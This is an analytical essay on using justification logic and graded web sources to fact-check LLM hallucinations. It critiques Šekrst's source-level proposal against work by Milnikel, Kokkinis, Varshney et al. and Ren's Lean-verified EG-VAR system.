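The basic logic doesn't rank any reason above another, so a Tuyuca speaker's having seen the game and a rumour about it are just two terms. Kokkinis (2018), in *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic*, gives the example of hearing something from an unreliable friend or reading it in a reliable newspaper, and says that classical justification logic can't express the difference in trust. Several logicians have added numbers to the logic to express such differences. Šekrst mentions fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, but cites none of their systems.

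Robert Milnikel's is the closest to what she needs. As Ghari (2014), in *Justification Logics in a Fuzzy Setting*, explains, Milnikel writes t:ᵣF for having at least degree r of confidence in the reliability of t as evidence for F. Application then becomes

s:ᵣ(F → G) → (t:ₚF → [s·t]:ᵣₚG)

where rp is r multiplied by p. If a reader trusts one page to degree 0.9 and another to degree 0.8, a conclusion that needs both gets at least 0.72. Confidence drops quickly in longer arguments, and a conclusion that depends on ten reasons of degree 0.9 is guaranteed only about 0.35. Under Milnikel's version of Sum, a pool of two reasons keeps at least the degree of either one, but nothing guarantees that it gets a higher degree than both.

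Milnikel's degrees measure trust in the source, which Šekrst found missing from a model's confidence. In his logic, statements are still either true or false. Ghari thinks that a logic of uncertain justifications should be fuzzy throughout, and works out several versions, which combine degrees differently. Two reasons of degree 0.5 yield at least 0.25 if one multiplies, 0.5 if one takes the lower degree, and 0 under a third rule, which adds the degrees and subtracts 1. For the errors Šekrst discusses, Milnikel's approach seems preferable, because the claim that the Mona Lisa dates from 1815 is simply false, and only the trustworthiness of the sources comes in degrees.

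Kokkinis uses probabilities instead. In his logic, P≥0.3(t:F) means that t justifies F with a probability of at least 30%. This isn't the probability that F is true, since without Factivity a page can support a false claim with probability 1. But the language can also express a weakened form of Factivity, P≥0.9(t:F → F), which means there is at most a 10% chance that t supports F and F is false. If the page supports F with probability 1, then F is at least 90% likely to be true. A checker could use formulas like this to trust a good source without treating it as infallible. Kokkinis also proves that adding probabilities doesn't change the complexity class of deciding what is provable.

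Lehmann and Studer (2020), in *Subset models for justification logic*, treat a reason t as a set of possible situations, so that t justifies F if F is true in all of them. They add probabilities to handle uncertain reasons. As with the other systems, someone must decide how far to trust the newspaper before calculating anything.

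## How would the proposed source check work, and does the logic support it?

Šekrst's check would split a model's answer into small claims, search the web for each one, and grade the pages it finds by how trustworthy their websites are. Her example is a sentence that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote about the Victorian neurologist John Russell Reynolds. It gives his birthplace as London, his year of birth as 1820, and the University of London as the place where he trained in medicine. The part about his studies is right, but Reynolds was born in Romsey, Hampshire, in 1828. Šekrst doesn't mention the errors and even uses his birth in London as her sample claim p, so the example is a better test of her method than she seems to have intended.

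She takes the example and most of the procedure from Varshney, Yao and colleagues' *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2023). In their system, the model writes one sentence at a time and then lists the sentence's key concepts, which in this example are London, 1820, medicine and University of London. The system picks out the concepts the model was uncertain about, scoring each by its least probable piece of text because an average would hide some uncertainty. For example, a model that is uncertain who the US president is will give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe" it will give "Biden" a very high one.

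The model turns each doubtful concept into a yes-or-no question, such as whether Reynolds was born in London. The model then answers the question using text from a Bing search. If the answer is no, it rewrites the sentence to match that text before moving on to the next one. Correcting errors early matters because GPT-3.5 was more likely to get a sentence wrong if it had already made a mistake in the same article.

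Varshney and colleagues tried this on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each article by hand. The share of sentences with hallucinations fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. When the system checked every concept, web search caught about 88% of the wrong ones, compared with 46% when the model relied only on its own memory, which supports Šekrst's decision to look outside the model. But the search also led the system to reject about 32% of the correct concepts. The topics came from long Wikipedia articles and were well covered online, so the method would probably do worse on the obscure facts that models most often make up. The tests also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so they provide little evidence of how much a current model would gain.

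Šekrst also proposes grading sources on five levels, since a search engine can rank a bad page highly. She mentions "Google bombing", in which people manipulate the rankings, as when a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush.

| Level | Kind of source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Highly credible | Papers in reputable journals, Britannica Online, government pages |
| t2 | Reliable but editable | Wikipedia |
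| t3 | Reputable news outlets | Established news organizations |
| t4 | Social media | Users' posts |
| t5 | Unverified | Blogs, forums, personal websites |

Her paper includes a short sketch in Python code that extracts the domain from a page's address, looks it up in a prepared list, and returns the level. For an English Wikipedia page (en.wikipedia.org), the result would be t2. If that page supported the claim p, the system would record t2:p. Šekrst reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether grading the sources would remove more errors than Varshney and colleagues' check, which doesn't grade them.

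### What the sketch leaves open

The code grades a page by its address and ignores its content. For example, Šekrst's sample search result includes a Wikipedia entry for Reynolds that gives his date of birth as 10 April 1854. The function would grade this page t2 even though it contradicts the claim that Reynolds was born in 1820. The date is presumably placeholder text, because she adapted the sample from an example in Microsoft's developer guide *Handling the web search response*, replacing an entry called "Dinghy sailing", and its search address still refers to Mount Rainier.

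The procedure she extends already has a step in which a model reads the retrieved text, and she probably means to keep it. The model would then answer "no" to the question about 1820, and the t2 would attach to that answer. But a language model would again be deciding what a page supports. In one failure of Varshney and colleagues' system, GPT-3.5 had written that a man called Harry S. Kennedy was the 35th president of the United States. The system searched and changed the name to John F. Kennedy. The new sentence is true and any encyclopedia would support it, but the article was supposed to be about Harry S. Kennedy.

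Šekrst also doesn't say what to do when sources disagree. Suppose a t1 page gives Reynolds's birthplace as London and a t2 page gives it as Romsey. The system could use the source with the highest level, but she warns that t1 sources may be out of date, and in that case it would select an old error over its correction.

Domains missing from the list get a sixth level, t6, which appears in the code but not in the text. The simplest fix is to treat them as t5, which already covers unverified websites. A good but little-known journal would then rank with personal blogs until someone added it to the list. The lookup also requires an exact match, so someone would have to list the Croatian Wikipedia separately from the English one. The order of the lowest levels is debatable, because a historian's blog about Victorian medicine ranks below an anonymous social media post.

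The sketch uses the public Bing Search APIs, which let other programs run searches until Microsoft retired them on 11 August 2025. Microsoft's retirement notice recommends Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies web data to AI agents, but Neowin quoted a complaint that developers can't access the raw content through it. The proposal doesn't depend on Bing, however, because any search service that returns page addresses would do.

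### Combining and pooling reasons

So far the proposal needs a list of websites and hardly any logic. Šekrst then suggests a use for each of four axioms: Application, Sum, Positive introspection and Negative introspection. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of these uses, so neither the objections below nor the replies on her behalf come from the literature.

For Application, Šekrst suggests storing reasons from earlier searches. If the system already has high-level reasons for F and for "if F then G", it can skip the search for G, "since the logic guarantees it". But the logic guarantees only a reason for G, and without Factivity G may still be false. Suppose the system has stored the false claim that Reynolds was born in 1820, and the correct conditional that if he was born in 1820, he was at least 75 when he died in 1896. It would conclude without searching that he lived to at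 least 75, when in fact he died at 68.

The axiom doesn't give G a level either. If each premise has a probability of 90%, there is at most a 20% chance that one or the other is false, so G is at least 80% likely to be true. In general,

P(G) ≥ P(F) + P(F → G) − 1

With ten premises at 90% each, the same reasoning guarantees nothing about the conclusion. Giving the conclusion the level of its weakest premise would therefore rate it too highly in long arguments.

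Šekrst could reply that she would use only high-level reasons, and that she expects such cases to be rare for simple prompts. A system could also store a probability with each claim and search again when the guarantee became too weak. There is some evidence that checking an argument's premises separately helps. Varshney and colleagues tested 50 questions that each required combining two facts, such as the headquarters of a company identified only by its founder. GPT-3.5 got 54% wrong on its own and 38% wrong with one web search. When the system checked each step, the error rate fell to 26%, which is still high.

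Šekrst's example of a useful conditional is the question "Does smoking cause cancer?" Stored as "if Ann smokes, Ann has cancer", it would give many smokers a false diagnosis. "If Ann smokes, her risk of cancer is higher" would work. Storing results also conflicted with Microsoft's *Legal Terms for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM*, under which users "must not cache or copy results", though storing only the system's verdicts might have been acceptable.

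Conflicting sources are a more serious problem for Application. Suppose one page says Reynolds was born in London and another says he wasn't. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a system that also has reasons for the truths of logic could combine the two pages into a reason for any claim, including that the Mona Lisa dates from 1815. To prevent this, the system would have to resolve disagreements before storing anything, or at least refuse to combine reasons that contradict each other.

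Šekrst wants to use the Sum axiom to promote claims, so that two t2 sources for the same claim would bring it closer to t1. The axiom provides no basis for this, because it covers only what a pool of reasons supports, not how strongly.

A promotion rule would have to come from outside the logic, and it could be a good rule if the sources were independent. For example, a claim might be as likely to be true as false, and two sources might each be right nine times in ten. If their errors are independent, both will support a true claim with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a false one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A claim that both support therefore has a probability of 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, of being true. If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 90%. Websites often copy each other, so two different domains are poor evidence of independence.

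Šekrst compares promotion to a principle of Ruđer Bošković, an eighteenth-century scientist and philosopher from Dubrovnik, who counted confirmation in a large number of cases among the reasons for accepting a general law. But a thousand websites giving London as Reynolds's birthplace are a thousand reports of one case, possibly all from the same mistaken source. The comparison would work better for reports based on different evidence, such as a baptismal register and a family letter.

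Šekrst's notation makes pooling harder to express because t2 stands for a whole level of sources instead of one particular reason. If two editable encyclopedias both support p, the formula t2:p can't distinguish them, and pooling them gives t2+t2, which looks like one reason counted twice. It would be clearer to give each page its own term and record its level separately.

### Checking reasons

Positive introspection requires a further reason, !t, which certifies that t justifies p. Šekrst would implement it by repeating the procedure with another search engine and checking whether the results match. Suppose the first engine finds Wikipedia and the second finds Britannica, and both sources give Romsey as Reynolds's birthplace. Britannica is then a second reason to believe he was born there, but it doesn't certify that the system read the Wikipedia page correctly, so this is a case for Sum.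 If both engines find the same Wikipedia page, the code will give it the same level both times because the address is the same.

The best defence of using a second search engine is that it guards against manipulated rankings, one of Šekrst's original worries. People who push a page to the top of one engine's results may not manage it on another. But this only helps if the two engines get their results from different sources. According to Neowin, DuckDuckGo built its search on Bing's API, and Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* cites reports that the retirement would not affect large customers like DuckDuckGo. Comparing Bing with DuckDuckGo could therefore mean comparing Bing's results with themselves.

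A real counterpart to !t would reread the page to check whether it supports the claim. Šekrst comes closer to this when she likens Positive introspection to guardrail software from the chipmaker Nvidia, in which a second language model checks the first. But the axiom guarantees a certificate whenever t justifies p, while an actual checker will sometimes miss good support or approve bad support.

The checker would need more than the model's own explanation of its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justifications. The difference is small, but the justifications didn't help. For factual questions, rewriting the justifications with information from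 external fact-checking did help automated judges, which favours Šekrst's emphasis on outside sources.

Negative introspection certifies that t fails to justify p. To check this, Šekrst would search for a straight "no" and store the answer if its source had a high enough level. But a "no" gives a reason to think p is false, which goes further than failing to justify p. Suppose p is the claim that Reynolds was born in London. If page u says he was born in Romsey, it gives a reason to think p is false, written u:¬p. If page t discusses his medical writings and never mentions his birthplace, it only fails to justify p, written ¬t:p.

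The formula u:¬p also does not imply ¬u:p unless we assume that the source is consistent. A carelessly written web page can give London in one paragraph and Romsey in the next, and so support both p and ¬p.

Šekrst could fairly say that a "no" is more useful to a fact-checker than the certificate the axiom describes, since showing that a sentence is false takes evidence against it. But a checker also needs to record when it has found nothing either way, because her account of hallucination is about claims with no support. Varshney and colleagues' prompt lets the model answer only yes or no, so the model may well answer "no" when a page doesn't mention the matter. That could be one reason their system rejected so many correct concepts. A third answer, "not found", would separate claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address.

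### A system whose grades only fall

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents EG-VAR, a system that handles several of these problems more strictly. It answers questions about tables and checks the reasoning in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A language model proposes an answer and a proof. The proof may use only values that a tool has fetched from the table, plus rules, prepared beforehand for each table, that specify what its cells mean. The proof therefore links the answer to its source, which Šekrst's code does not do. If Lean rejects every proof the model offers, the system gives no answer.

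EG-VAR has four grades of evidence: Verified, Supported, Plausible and Speculative. A grade can go down but never up, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Two Supported sources would remain Supported no matter how many others were added, so Šekrst's promotion rule is incompatible with the system. Never raising a grade is safer when nobody knows whether the sources are independent, but it also ignores the extra support that independent sources provide.

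EG-VAR, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered all 120 questions about tables correctly. With the same tools but no proof checking, the same model answered 114 correctly. Ren had supplied a correct formal version of each question in advance, which accounts for some of the gap. One of the six it missed without proof checking asked which "time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude. The model answered with a time of day, but Ren's formal version required a date.

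Sonnet got 84.2% of the questions right when it had to translate them into Lean itself, compared with 95% with the tools alone, but it declined or gave up on eight questions instead of guessing. In 3.3% of cases, it mistranslated the question and Lean accepted a proof of the wrong claim. For example, when asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, it left out "top five" and averaged all the companies. The error rate was 1.7% with Claude Opus, a stronger model, but Ren reran only nine of the questions that Sonnet had failed and reused Sonnet's other results. Both error rates are for questions about tables, and ordinary prose from the web would presumably be harder to translate.

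Ren also changed figures in some tables to see whether models would follow them. In one test, the table gave Egypt a population of 12 and Yemen about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both numbers and still answered that Egypt had more people. EG-VAR answered Yemen, as the table required. For Šekrst's purposes, Sonnet's answer shows that a model may ignore a source even after reading it correctly. But Egypt does have more people than Yemen, so Sonnet's answer was true. "Verified" in EG-VAR means that the claim follows from the table under the prepared rules, and the table may be wrong.

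The connection with justification logic is slight. Ren calls graded evidence "operationally close to a justification term" and cites Artemov's 2008 paper, but the proofs use Lean's own logic, not Artemov's axioms, so the results don't test the four uses that Šekrst proposes. EG-VAR also doesn't rank sources. Ren leaves disagreements between sources to future work and suggests lowering a claim from Verified to Supported when one appears. That would flag the conflict over Egypt's population, but choosing between the tables would still require judging which source to trust, which is the purpose of Šekrst's levels.
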